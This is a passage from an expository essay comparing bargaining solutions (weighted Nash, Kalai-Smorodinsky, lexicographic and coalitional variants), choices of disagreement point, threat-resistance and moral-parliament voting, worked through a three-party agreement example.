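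Kıbrıs notes that some versions treat the parties unequally. A simple one makes the parties' fractions proportional to their weights. In the example, it gives about 77 to A, 46 to B and 31 to C, which is about one and a half times what each would get at the random dictator point. C does much worse than under weighted Nash because this version requires A's fraction to be two and a half times C's, even though the three-party plan can help C with little loss to the others.

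Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, giving a member more copies does not give its goals more weight. If the agreement is treated as one between ten equal members, five with A's utilities, three with B's and two with C's, the Nash solution is the same as the weighted one, but Kalai-Smorodinsky still gives all ten 62.2. Treutlein objects with an example in which three agents divide one unit of surplus and two of them have the same goal. Kalai-Smorodinsky puts half the surplus into the shared goal and half into the third agent's goal, whereas Nash puts two thirds into the shared goal and one third into the other. Treutlein thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky division is wrong because it counts two agents for no more than one. This objection is persuasive if the parties are people with equal claims, but less so if they represent causes and the number of supporters shouldn't matter.

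### The axiom that separates the two solutions

With two parties of equal weight, both solutions satisfy three axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the chosen option is on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the set of feasible utilities and the disagreement point unchanged, both parties get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a party's utilities doesn't change the chosen option.

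Nash's fourth axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. It shares its name with Arrow's condition from the previous section but is a different condition, so Kıbrıs uses the clearer name contraction independence. It requires that if the rule chooses an option from a set, it still chooses that option when some of the others are removed. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with individual monotonicity, which requires that if new options appear and the other parties' greatest possible gains stay the same, the remaining party does not end up with less.

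The proofs show how each solution depends on its fourth axiom. Nash's proof rescales the utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1). No feasible point can lie above the line on which the two utilities add up to 2, since moving slightly from (1, 1) towards such a point would increase the product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric triangle bounded above by that line. Symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1) from the triangle, and contraction independence then requires the same choice from the original set.

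The other proof starts with a smaller set of options and then enlarges it. We rescale utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and each party's best outcome is 1, and call the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (x, x). We first consider only the lotteries over (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (x, x). This set is symmetric, so the shared axioms select (x, x). Restoring the other options doesn't change either party's best outcome, so by monotonicity each party still gets at least x. Since (x, x) is on the Pareto frontier, it is the only option that gives both parties at least x.

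Kıbrıs notes that dropping symmetry and keeping Nash's other axioms leaves exactly the weighted Nash rules. These rules suit an agreement that has already assigned unequal weights, but the axioms don't determine what those weights should be.

The argument for contraction independence is that parties who have settled on an option have no reason to reconsider when an option they rejected turns out to be unavailable. Suppose C's own plan, to which neither solution gave any probability, became impossible. Weighted Nash would still choose the lottery worth 64, 64 and 56. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain, and C's greatest possible gain would fall from 100 to 70. The result would change to about 66.7, 66.7 and 46.7, a loss of more than 15 points for C. The weighted sum, normalised over the available plans, would instead raise C from 0 to 70.

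Critics reply that rejected options can affect what a party may reasonably expect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Luce and Raiffa's suggestion that a party's level of aspiration changes with the best outcome it could hope for. In *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, Nakamura (2025) objects that Nash's axiom demands the same choice even when losing the other options greatly changes the balance of bargaining power. These objections are stronger for negotiators than for an arbitrator. C could never have obtained its own plan without the others' consent, and it isn't obvious why an unrealistic hope should strengthen its claim.

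The case for monotonicity is more convincing. Suppose two parties with equal weights can choose between (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), and both solutions pick the last. Then someone discovers a plan worth (100, 70). The new plan has the largest product, so Nash selects it and the second party loses 5 points, even though the parties now have better options and nobody's best outcome has changed. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each party about 76.9, so both gain. Under Nash, the second party would have a reason to keep the new plan secret. But the first party gains 25 points when the second loses 5, and a rule that never allows such exchanges will sometimes give up a lot to protect one party.

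Treutlein prefers Nash, partly because another axiom, the economist Terje Lensberg's multilateral stability, can replace contraction independence. It requires that if some parties' results are fixed and the others renegotiate what remains, they reach the same result as before. Weighted Nash satisfies this axiom in the example. With C's utility fixed at 56, A and B would again end up at 64 each, because C's part of the product is now a constant. This seems useful for an agreement whose parties might later reopen parts of it.

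The Nash solution also has support from models of actual bargaining. In one that Kıbrıs describes, two parties take turns proposing how to divide something, and the result approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. Another game leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so an arbitrator can't choose between the two solutions based on such models alone.

### Strong preferences and cautious parties

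Both solutions respond to strength of preference, but only as measured on each party's own scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two meanings of the claim that more is at stake for one party than for another. It can mean that the difference between two options is larger for the first party on some common scale, or that the first party considers this choice more important, compared with its other choices, than the second party does. Both solutions can use only the second kind of information.

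With only two plans, even that information is missing. In the earlier choice between saving one party's life and sparing another a mild inconvenience, both solutions pick a coin toss if the parties have equal weights and disagreement leaves each with its worse result. Kıbrıs mentions the general criticism that two disputes with the same set of utilities and the same disagreement point get the same solution, however different they are in other ways.

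In a three-option example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two moral theories, and disagreement is worth (0, 0). Weighted Nash selects the middle option whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, partly because that option is worth 0.7 to each theory, much more than the expected 0.5 from a coin toss between the extremes.

The weighted sum also selects the middle option for exactly this range of weights, but the two rules differ outside it. If the first theory has a weight of 0.8, the sum selects (1, 0), which gives the second theory nothing. The Nash solution is a lottery with a 1/3 chance of (1, 0) and a 2/3 chance of the middle option, worth 0.8 to the first theory and about 0.47 to the second. So the advantage of the Nash solution is less in finding compromises the sum would miss than in still giving something to the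 theory with less weight when the weights are unequal.

Both solutions pass the test in which A's utility for the three-party plan falls from 60 to 5 while its ranking of the plans stays the same. Weighted Nash moves most of the probability to the two-party plan and includes a small chance of C's plan. The parties' utilities are then about 61, 69 and 20. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each party about 44. C loses utility under both solutions because A objects more strongly, and under Nash C falls to its guaranteed minimum.

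However, because these utilities measure attitudes to gambles, both solutions can give a party a worse deal for being cautious. Kıbrıs uses the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union, where the two sides must agree on the country's tariff on European goods. The tariff t can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the Union's utility is 1 − t, and the country's is t. Both solutions set the tariff at 0.5. If the country is more averse to risk, so that its utility is the square root of t, the Nash tariff falls to about 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff to about 0.38, even though the country still ranks all the tariffs the same way.

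The same thing could happen to A. If it were more cautious, it might rate the two-party plan at 90 and the three-party plan at 80, because it would value a certain compromise more highly relative to a gamble on its own plan. Weighted Nash would then choose the three-party plan for certain, which A likes less. Caution may well weaken people in real negotiations, but it is hard to see why an arbitrator should penalise it.

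### Coin tosses and compromises

Both solutions depend only on expected utilities, so they don't distinguish a real compromise from a lottery over extremes with the same expected values. C's 56 points under weighted Nash are an average over two possible outcomes of the draw: the three-party plan, worth 70 to C, and the two-party plan, worth 0. A plan that gave the parties 64, 64 and 56 for certain would score the same as the lottery under this rule.

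Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious objection. If the donor who can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals gives both theories equal credence, and each pound does as much good as the last, then dividing the money equally is a Nash solution, but so is a coin toss that sends all the money to one cause. Most people who want to divide the money wouldn't be just as happy with the toss, so the Nash solution doesn't capture what attracts them to a compromise.

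One defence is that if many donors each toss a coin, the total will divide almost equally anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this solves a coordination problem between donors and leaves the original question open. The defence helps even less when an agreement makes one choice about everything, because a single draw can't average out.

Peitler and Schlag show that neither solution can be the choice of a group whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Their proof uses two parties and two plans, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), with disagreement at (0, 0). Both solutions are symmetric and Pareto optimal, so they must pick a coin toss between the plans, worth (0.5, 0.5), over either plan. A group that chose this way would have to prefer the toss to both plans, which the axioms don't allow, as explained in the coin-toss objection to Harsanyi's theorem. The proof uses only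 symmetry and Pareto optimality, so it also applies to any other bargaining solution with these properties.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, turns this into an axiom called no benefit of randomisation. An option that is among the best without lotteries must still be among the best when lotteries are available. Together with a few standard axioms, this leads back to a normalised sum, with each party's utility set to 0 at disagreement and 1 at its best option. Peitler also derives a weighted version. In the example, that version chooses the two-party plan, so satisfying these axioms leaves C with nothing.

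People who favour lotteries say that fairness can justify them, for example when two people have equal claims to something that only one can have. Peitler offers three replies:

- People may care about how a decision comes about. Someone might prefer losing a public coin toss to losing without one. In that case the public toss is a different outcome with higher utilities, and the axioms allow a group to prefer it. To test whether randomness itself has value, one should imagine a secret toss.
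- A toss is a natural way to break a tie, and a rational arbitrator may use one when the options are equally good.
- A toss prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring someone, but a theory of what an arbitrator ought to do can assume that there is no bias.

Peitler adds that fairness may require only equal consideration, and cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that it decides clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. The comparison is weak because commercial disputes are usually about what a contract or the law already requires, so they differ from conflicts between parties who want different things and have made no mistake.

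The replies work well for one indivisible item and two equal claims, where any rule can allow a toss as a tie-breaker. They don't help C, because the weighted sum puts the two-party plan ahead by 64 to 62, so there is no tie to break and C gets no chance. C also doesn't need to enjoy a public draw to prefer an expected 56 points to a certain 0.

A group that uses lotteries gives up consistency over time. If it prefers the lottery to both of the plans in it, after the draw it will prefer to draw again. In one undecided person, this looks like a failure to decide, but parties to an agreement can make the first draw binding and have a computer carry out the result. They also don't need the coherent preferences of a single agent, only terms that each can accept in advance, and a fair chance gives C a reason to sign. The argument that lotteries are fair therefore seems stronger for agreements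 than for moral uncertainty, but it supports a lottery only when no definite plan offers the parties about the same as the lottery does.

### How Kalai-Smorodinsky can waste utility

With three or more parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can violate Pareto optimality, one of its own axioms. Suppose disagreement is worth (0, 0, 0) and there are two plans, worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The first two parties want different plans, and the third is equally happy with both. Every party's greatest possible gain is 1, so the rule gives all three the largest equal payoff possible. A coin toss between the plans gives the first two parties 0.5 each, and they can't both have more. The rule therefore gives everyone 0.5, although the coin toss would give the third party 1 without leaving the others worse off.

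The calculation makes the standard assumption of free disposal, as Kıbrıs does, meaning that a party can always accept less utility than an option offers. Every lottery over the two plans gives the third party as much utility as the other two combined, so without free disposal the only outcome with equal fractions would be (0, 0, 0), which is even worse.

This can't happen with two parties. If a feasible option gave the first party x and the second more than x, mixing in a small chance of the first party's best option would lift both above x, so (x, x) could not have been the furthest point with equal fractions. With three parties, the only way to give the first more may be to take something from the second, while the third has plenty to spare. Treutlein notes that the solution is difficult to extend beyond two parties, and Peitler and Schlag define it only for two. The solution causes no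 waste in the example with A, B and C, because the point where each gets 62.2 is on the Pareto frontier.

The usual repair is a lexicographic rule. It first makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then makes the second smallest as large as possible among the options that achieve this, and so on. This selects (0.5, 0.5, 1) and removes the waste.

But as Nakamura notes, the repaired rule is no longer continuous, so a small change in the options can produce a large change in the result. Suppose a new plan were worth 0.51 to each party. It would raise the smallest fraction from 0.5 to 0.51, so the repaired rule would select it. The third party's fraction would fall from 1 to 0.51, while the other two would each gain 0.01. The Nash solution would keep the coin toss between the original plans. An agreement could adopt the repaired rule, but its result could then jump suddenly, which is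 what made the weighted sum unattractive to C.

### Rules between the two

The choice between the two solutions matters more for some sets of options than for others. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, calculates the largest possible distance between them for two equally weighted parties, when disagreement is worth 0 and each party's best outcome is worth 1. This distance is about 0.37, measured as a straight line on a graph of the two utilities, and occurs when the set of options has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). Nash selects (0.5, 1), which gives the second party its best outcome. Kalai-Smorodinsky selects (2/3, 2/3), which gives both parties the same utility despite the second party's advantage.

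The normalised sum can be about 0.71 away from both bargaining solutions. This happens when the available plans are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.001) to the two parties. The third plan has the largest total, by 0.001, so the sum gives the first party everything, while both bargaining solutions stay close to (0.5, 0.5). For two equal parties, whether to use a bargaining solution can therefore matter more than which one is used.

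Some other rules fall between the two, including the continuous Raiffa solution. It starts at the disagreement point and raises both utilities in tiny steps, each in proportion to what the parties could still gain. Steinerberger finds that this solution lies almost on a direct path from Nash to Kalai-Smorodinsky. In the extreme case above, it ends at about (0.6, 0.8).

Nakamura describes a class of rules that has the two solutions as its extremes. The theorem keeps scale invariance, equal treatment of the parties, continuity and a slightly weaker form of Pareto optimality, but weakens contraction independence. The weaker axiom requires the choice to stay the same after options are removed only if all the parties have the same greatest possible gain as one another, both before and after the removal. Because the rules are scale invariant, one can rescale any problem to make these gains equal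 before the removal. The axiom then allows a different choice when the removal lowers some parties' greatest possible gains more than others'.

Every rule in the class scores an option by turning each party's utility into a fraction of that party's greatest possible gain, raising each fraction to the power of a weight, and multiplying the results. The weights can differ from option to option. Nakamura explains this with an imaginary panel of experts. Each expert considers many sets of weights, takes some more seriously than others, and reports the least favourable score. An optimistic planner then uses the highest score that any expert reports.

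A single expert produces the Nash solution by accepting only equal weights, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution by taking every set of weights equally seriously. In the second case, the least favourable weights put all the weight on the party with the smallest fraction, so the option's score is that fraction. An expert who accepted some unequal weights but rejected the extreme ones would produce a rule that gives the worst-off party more priority than Nash does and less than Kalai-Smorodinsky does.

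The example leaves little room for a compromise between the two solutions, since their unweighted versions give C 70 and 62.2. The theorem also assumes that the parties count equally, so it doesn't directly give a compromise rule for weights of 50, 30 and 20. But it makes the disagreement about the fourth axiom look less like a choice between two incompatible ideas of fairness. Parties that can't agree on either solution could negotiate over how much to protect the worst-off.

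*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) weakens the independence requirement in another way and derives a class of rules that return a set of outcomes. The set always includes the outcomes that some weighted Nash rule would choose, and in the most permissive case it includes every outcome that can't be improved for all parties at once. This leaves room for considerations that a single formula can't capture, but a single target would still have to be chosen from the set.

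## What happens if the parties do not agree

Both bargaining solutions measure gains from the disagreement point, which the example has so far set at 0 for everyone. For human negotiators, this point is whatever would happen if they walked away. Simulated deliberators can't walk away, and if their conclusions differ, nothing happens until the agreement's rule turns those conclusions into a choice. The agreement therefore has to specify what counts as disagreement.

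Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same problem with moral theories, which bargain only in a metaphorical sense. They pick a disagreement point that makes the rule give satisfactory results. This works less well for an agreement, because the parties will disagree about which results are satisfactory. The parties could instead use what would have happened without the agreement, but nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that they avoided.

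The disagreement point excludes every option that some party likes less than disagreement. It also gives better terms to parties that have little to gain from agreeing, because weighted Nash responds to percentage changes in gains. The table shows the result for the five plans under four disagreement points. The last row assumes that A can harm C without losing anything itself.

| What the parties fall back on | Disagreement point (A, B, C) | Weighted Nash result (A, B, C) |
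|---|---|---|
| Each party's worst plan | 0, 0, 0 | 64, 64, 56 |
| Random dictator point | 50, 30, 20 | 68.5, 68.5, 40.1 |
| A status quo that only C likes | 0, 0, 70 | 48, 48, 76 |
| Each party's guaranteed minimum | 0, 0, −50 | 75.4, 75.4, 16 |

### Who gains from each disagreement point

Starting from each party's worst outcome helps parties whose worst outcome is mild. Developers at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried the Nash solution in software that divides a budget among moral views, and found the results very sensitive to the disagreement point. One of them gave an example in which a global view, which cares about suffering everywhere, and a local view, which cares mainly about what happens nearby, must choose between two options. Measured from the status quo, the first option is worth 2 to the global view and 10 to the local view, and the second is worth 4 and 6.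 The Nash solution picks the second option because it has the larger product, 24 against 20.

The worst possible outcome is 10,000 points below the status quo for the global view, but only 2 points below it for the local view. Measured from that outcome, the first option is worth 10,002 points to the global view and 12 to the local view, and the second is worth 10,004 and 8. The products are now about 120,000 and 80,000, so the first option wins. The second option is still worth 2 points more to the global view, but that adds very little to a gain of about 10,000.

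The worst outcome also depends on which options are listed. In the grant-maker's choice between cash transfers, vegan leaflets and disease eradication, the Nash solution with equal credences selects disease eradication if each theory's gains are measured from its worst option among the three. Adding the rat study as a fourth option lowers the starting point of the theory that counts all animals from 10 to −50, and the solution switches to cash transfers. Range normalisation produced the same reversal, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt again propose considering only options on the Pareto frontier.

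The random dictator point favours parties with large weights. It is worth 50 to A, and the three-party plan is worth only 10 points more, so each step towards the two-party plan is a large percentage gain for A. Under weighted Nash, measuring gains from this point instead of from 0 raises the probability of the two-party plan from 20% to about 43% and lowers C's utility from 56 to 40.1. C also loses under Kalai-Smorodinsky, where the utilities change from 62.2 for everyone to about 68.5, 56 and 49. The random dictator point guarantees C at least 20, but weighted Nash already guaranteed that when gains started from 0.

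Combining the random dictator point with weighted Nash also counts the weights twice, once in the disagreement point and once in the exponents of the Nash formula. If the parties keep the random dictator point but multiply their gains without weights, they get about 64.2, 64.2 and 55.2, almost the same as under weighted Nash with a disagreement point of (0, 0, 0).

Risk-averse parties do badly under weighted Nash when gains are measured from 0, and the philosopher Harry Lloyd objects in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that the random dictator point penalises them too. He imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the health theory is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its cause's share of the money. A certain 36% of the money is then worth as much to it as a 60% chance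 of all of it. With gains measured from the random dictator point, weighted Nash gives its cause only about half the money, but the cause would get even less, about 43%, if gains were measured from each theory's worst outcome.

Using the status quo as the disagreement outcome favours whoever is content with it. If the present situation is worth 70 to C and nothing to A and B, C can hold out for more than the three-party plan offers. Weighted Nash then adds a one-in-five chance of C's own plan, which gives C 76 despite its having the smallest weight. If one party prefers the disagreement outcome to every alternative, no bargain is possible. For example, if disagreement led to a world without people, and one party wanted nobody to exist, the rule could never choose anything else.

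Each party could also fall back on its own share of the resources, which favours parties that can do well alone. The developers at Rethink Priorities started with this disagreement point and found that it often left nothing to trade. Each party tended to have an option that suited its moral view very well, so it preferred spending its own share to any compromise. When the developers measured gains from a neutral zero instead, the parties reached compromises, but many would have preferred their own share of the budget.

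A party's guaranteed minimum is the most it can secure if everyone else tries to make things as bad as possible for it. If this is the starting point, no party can complain that it would have been safer alone, and there is room for many improvements because the minimum is so low. But few people can protect themselves against everyone else, so most people's minimum is terrible. This starting point also favors parties that are hard to hurt and good at hurting others.

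### How a party with almost no weight can win

Suppose a large party L has 99% of the weight and a small party S has 1%. Each has its own plan, worth 100 to itself and 0 to the other. If disagreement is worth 0 to both, weighted Nash gives S's plan a 1% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a different disagreement point can make S's plan certain. The condition is

S's weight / L's weight > (L's loss / L's margin) × (S's margin / S's gain).

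L's loss is how much more L values its own plan than S's plan, and S's gain is how much more S values its own plan than L's plan. Each party's margin is how much more that party values S's plan than disagreement.

If disagreement is still worth 0 to S, the last fraction is 1, and L's margin has to exceed 9,900. S therefore gets its way if L values disagreement at less than −9,900. L then gains so much from either plan that the 100 points between the plans hardly change its gain, but those points are all of S's gain.

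This form of fanaticism doesn't require S to claim enormous stakes, because it works through L's fear of disagreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether real cases meet the condition. A case where disagreement led to catastrophe might meet it if S didn't mind the catastrophe. S also benefits if it prefers disagreement to L's plan, because the rule then excludes L's plan and everything close to it.

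### Threats

Parties may also try to change the disagreement point. In a model that Nash published in 1953, each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these commitments determine the disagreement point. A party can gain by committing to harm the other, even if doing so would also harm itself, because the bargaining solution then gives it better terms. If the parties agree, nobody carries out the threats.

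*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, calculates what a threat is worth when two parties can pay each other. The parties choose the option that produces the most money in total and equally split the gain over what they would get without a deal. Each party then does best by committing to whatever would leave it furthest ahead of the other, or least far behind, if there were no deal. If one party gains the ability to do harm that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500. Both parties therefore have a reason to invent nastier weapons, even if they never use them.

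In the example, A's threat to leave C at −50 reduces C's result from 56 to 16. If A threatens to leave C at −70, the two-party plan becomes certain and C gets nothing. B benefits as much as A without threatening anyone.

A stipulated disagreement point offers some protection, since (0, 0, 0) doesn't change when A builds a weapon. The protection fails if the stipulation depends on what the parties could really do to each other, as guaranteed minimums do. A can also make threats while the parties are still negotiating the stipulation, and a party that can't change its real fallback may lie about it.

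### Defences against threats

Diffractor suggests requiring the disagreement point to be an equilibrium, meaning that no party could do better by changing only its own fallback. This rules out A's threat to harm C if A would do better by not carrying it out. If harming C makes no difference to A, the threat can still be part of an equilibrium. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can also act on a shared random signal, partly because they are much easier to compute.

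This defence gives up the principle that having more possible actions never leaves a party worse off. Diffractor gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, its driver can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will. Giving that driver a steering wheel lets the opponent demand that they take turns swerving.

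The defence also doesn't give a unique answer. Many games have several equilibria, and Diffractor treats the choice between them as an open question. With three or more parties, it is unclear what a group could achieve alone, because that depends on whether the others cooperate with each other. One commenter doubted that harsh threats are empty, since a party that can choose its policy in advance may do best by committing to carry one out. The commenter also noted that parties would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, so that the equilibrium suited them better.

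*Cooperative Oracles* starts instead from what each party considers fair. It formalises Yudkowsky's strategy for dealing with people who have different ideas of fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing $100. Ann thinks an even split is fair, but Bob demands $60. If Ann accepts with a probability just under 5/6, Bob gets just under $50 on average, which is less than an even split would give him, and they still reach a deal most of the time.

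In the general version, each party specifies a fair set, the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, the party must have some response that keeps the outcome in its fair set. Mixtures of acceptable responses must also be acceptable, and the set of acceptable responses must not change abruptly when the others' actions change slightly. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the fair sets overlap. The rule picks an outcome from the overlap for which no other outcome in the overlap is better for everyone.

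The post applies this to a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, both cooperate and get 1 each. In a second case, each player thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8, and lowers the limit on the other's score by 0.1 for every point that its own score falls short of 1.1. They then cooperate about 77% of the time and get about 0.77 each. Neither exploits the other, but because their ideas of fairness differ, each gets almost a quarter less than if both always cooperated.

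A party with very generous standards may accept as fair any outcome in which it cooperates. The overlap then contains everything from mutual cooperation to that party's complete exploitation, and the rule doesn't determine which to choose. The method also relies on parties controlling their own actions, since this is how they refuse unfair outcomes. When an agreement makes one choice for everyone, deliberators have no separate actions with which to refuse.

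Fallbacks could instead come from the bargains that the parties would make in smaller groups. In the example, each pair would reach a weighted Nash bargain that ignores the third party's preferences, and each party's fallback would be the least it gets from any of the three bargains. Each two-party bargain starts from what each party would get if the other chose alone, which is 0. Nobody gains by building a weapon, because no fallback depends on what one party could do to another. The disagreement point is about (60, 43, 0), and the parties get about 75, 75 and 17. C does badly because A and B would choose the two-party plan without C, so this method favours parties whose interests the others would serve anyway. It also can't protect a party from others who really want it to suffer.

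### Groups that could leave together

Individual fallbacks don't cover the possibility that A and B leave together. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash's axioms to groups. The resulting rule still subtracts each individual's disagreement utility before multiplying, but it uses a group's fallback only to exclude options when all its members would do better by leaving together.

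Suppose A and B could get 60 each by leaving together. Weighted Nash already gives them 64 each, so nothing changes. If the rule instead subtracted 60 from each of their utilities, A and B would get 76 each and C would get 14. If A and B could get 70 each by leaving, Vohra and Ray's rule would give them exactly 70 each and C 35, so C gives up only as much as it takes to keep them in the agreement.

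This result depends on a new axiom. Roughly, if the rule accepts one of two options, there must be some way to scale up the parties' utilities, using the same factors for both options, so that the rule still accepts it. Vohra and Ray consider the axiom weak and natural. Good objections to it are hard to find, but it is less obviously required by fairness than symmetry is.

Groups can also make a full agreement impossible. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three countries control pollution. Each unit of control benefits all three equally, but the cost to the country responsible rises steeply. If the countries are alike and all cooperate, each gets about 3.46. If one leaves, the other two still do better by cooperating with each other. The country that left benefits from their efforts and gets about 3.50, while the two that stay get about 2.89 each. Each country would rather be the one that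 leaves, and full cooperation doesn't produce enough to give all three 3.50.

Simulated deliberators can't leave halfway through, so this problem arises when the real parties decide whether to sign. If, without C, A and B could carry out the two-party plan or any lottery between that plan and their own plans, they could both do better than under any agreement that gave C something. A rule generous to C is then useful only if A and B need C's participation.

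### Dividing the resources instead

The parties may not need a joint goal. Lloyd would give each moral theory a share of the resources in proportion to its credence, then allow trades and contracts between the theories. In his example, a donor gives 60% of the money to global health and 40% to future generations, regardless of how each theory treats risk.

When several contracts would benefit everyone, Lloyd needs a rule to choose between them. He considers only efficient contracts that leave nobody worse off than separate spending would. A party's satisfaction with a contract is the fraction of these contracts that the party likes no better than that one. The rule picks the contract that makes the lowest satisfaction among the parties as high as possible. The rule doesn't require utilities based on gambles, so parties that can't provide them can still take part.

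*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes when separate shares lead to trade. In one example, two parties represent different theories. One wants to save lives, while the other thinks the Earth is overpopulated and wants to reduce the population. With equal shares, their efforts would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to fund poverty relief, which each rates almost as highly as its favourite. If one had £1,000 and the other £1, the richer party might prefer to ignore the poorer one. If the parties' projects don't affect each other, each spends its own share. This probably explains why the developers at Rethink Priorities found so few bargains.

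The gains from agreement can be large when the parties would otherwise work against each other. In one of Lloyd's examples, two theories have 50 units of money each. A unit spent on X is worth 10 to the first theory and −10 to the second, a unit spent on Z has the reverse values, and a unit spent on Y is worth 9 to both. If they spend separately, the first buys only X, the second buys only Z, and each ends up with a total value of 0. If they agree to buy only Y, each gets 900.

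Dividing resources also limits fanaticism, which Plant counts as a serious advantage. A party with 0.01% of the weight gets 0.01% of the resources, however much it claims is at stake. The drawback is that, like range normalisation, this method also ignores real differences in stakes. Lloyd accepts that multiplying all of a theory's stakes by a hundred would change nothing. Lloyd's defence is that stakes can't be compared between theories, but this is less convincing when the parties are people.

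Choices that can't be divided are harder. Plant considers someone choosing between meat and salad who has 40% credence in a theory on which eating meat is seriously wrong. Under that theory, a meal with some meat is still almost as bad as the full meat meal. A lottery based on the credences ignores how much more is at stake under one theory than under the other.

Lloyd uses a lottery in which each party receives a segment of the numbers from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its weight. A number is drawn at random, and the party that owns it makes the choice. Before the draw, the parties can trade segments or promise to choose a particular option no matter who wins. If there are many indivisible items, holding a separate draw for each brings each party's total close to its proportional share.

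A, B and C have only one choice to make, so Lloyd's lottery without trading is the random dictator point. All three prefer the three-party plan to that point, so they have good reason to sign a contract before the draw. They would also all do better than that point under many lotteries between the two-party and three-party plans, but C wants a lower chance of the two-party plan than A and B do, so they would still need a bargaining rule to choose between these contracts.

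## A parliament of proportional delegates

Lloyd's lottery lets the parties make contracts before someone draws a number. In a moral parliament, simulated delegates negotiate the contracts. Each party gets seats in proportion to its weight, and the delegates bargain before they vote.

Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 for a single person unsure which moral theory is right. He developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord and sketched it in a 2009 blog post. His example was someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. The egoist delegates would win most votes, but the utilitarians could give up influence on other issues to get their way on the ones they care about most. The person might live selfishly except for donating part of their income to research on risks to human survival.

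Bostrom called the model imprecise. He wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but hadn't fully specified what that meant, and he hadn't defined who sets the agenda. In 2014, participants in the LessWrong thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* tried to fill these gaps, mostly with bargaining theory. In the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves replaced the debate and the vote with the weighted Nash solution. Newberry and Ord kept the vote in their 2021 account, which is the most detailed version of Bostrom's original idea. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* surveys the voting and bargaining methods behind the organisation's parliament software.

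### Delegates for parties instead of theories

Some proposals switch between delegates who represent moral theories and delegates who represent parties without noting the difference. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) recommends an automated parliament for steering AI agents. It describes the members first as stakeholders with different values, and then as delegates for moral theories, with 40% of the seats going to utilitarianism if people think it 40% likely to be correct. One participant in the LessWrong thread described an intermediate case, in which the members are simulated versions of one person who have developed along different paths.

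A theory's seats depend on how plausible it is, so new arguments can change them, whereas C has 20% because the parties agreed on that share. C can also refuse to sign, which a theory can't. A philosopher can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't make threats, but real parties would have to accept that restriction on their delegates, and could still threaten each other outside the parliament.

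A theory that is indifferent between all outcomes is easier to deal with as a party than as a group of delegates with votes. Greaves points out that the Nash version gives almost no guidance if one party is indifferent, because its gain is always 0 and so is every product. But the other parties can leave it out of the calculation without giving it any reason to object. In a parliament with votes, its delegates would still have votes to give away, and whoever received them would gain influence.

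### From seats to a vote

Suppose the parliament has 100 members: 50 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. A party with 0.01% of the weight would need a parliament of 10,000 to get a single seat, but adding simulated seats probably takes little compute. Someone puts forward a motion, which is a question with a list of possible answers. Newberry and Ord would leave the choice of motions to common sense. That may be good enough for one person's moral dilemmas, but in an agreement the party that writes the list has power over the others. If the list contained only the three parties' own plans, the parties could compromise only by drawing lots.

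The delegates can correct this themselves, because the rules let them propose new options while they negotiate. C has an obvious reason to look for something like the three-party plan, as A and B do for the two-party plan. This search for new options is an advantage of a parliament, since weighted sums and bargaining solutions start from a given set. But parties using a formula could also search for new options and rerun the formula whenever someone thought of a better plan.

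Delegates can also promise to vote for a compromise, or trade their votes on one motion for votes on another. They vote when the negotiation ends.

### Three ways to count the votes

Under plurality voting, each delegate votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. If the delegates vote sincerely, A's plan wins with 50 votes against 30 and 20, and B and C get nothing.

Approval voting lets each delegate vote for any number of options. If delegates approve every plan worth at least 50 to them, A's plan gets 50 approvals, the two-party plan gets 80, and the three-party plan wins with all 100, which is good for C. But A and B both prefer the two-party plan, and they can vote strategically to make it win. If they withhold approval from the three-party plan, it gets only C's 20 approvals.

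Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, call a voting method majoritarian if any group with more than half the votes can guarantee that its chosen option wins. Plurality and approval voting are both majoritarian. Their main test case has almost the same structure as the example here, with three factions, a compromise that two of them like and another that all three like. They argue that if only the two-faction compromise is available, a deterministic method can't give it any chance of winning without making the third faction's votes irrelevant.

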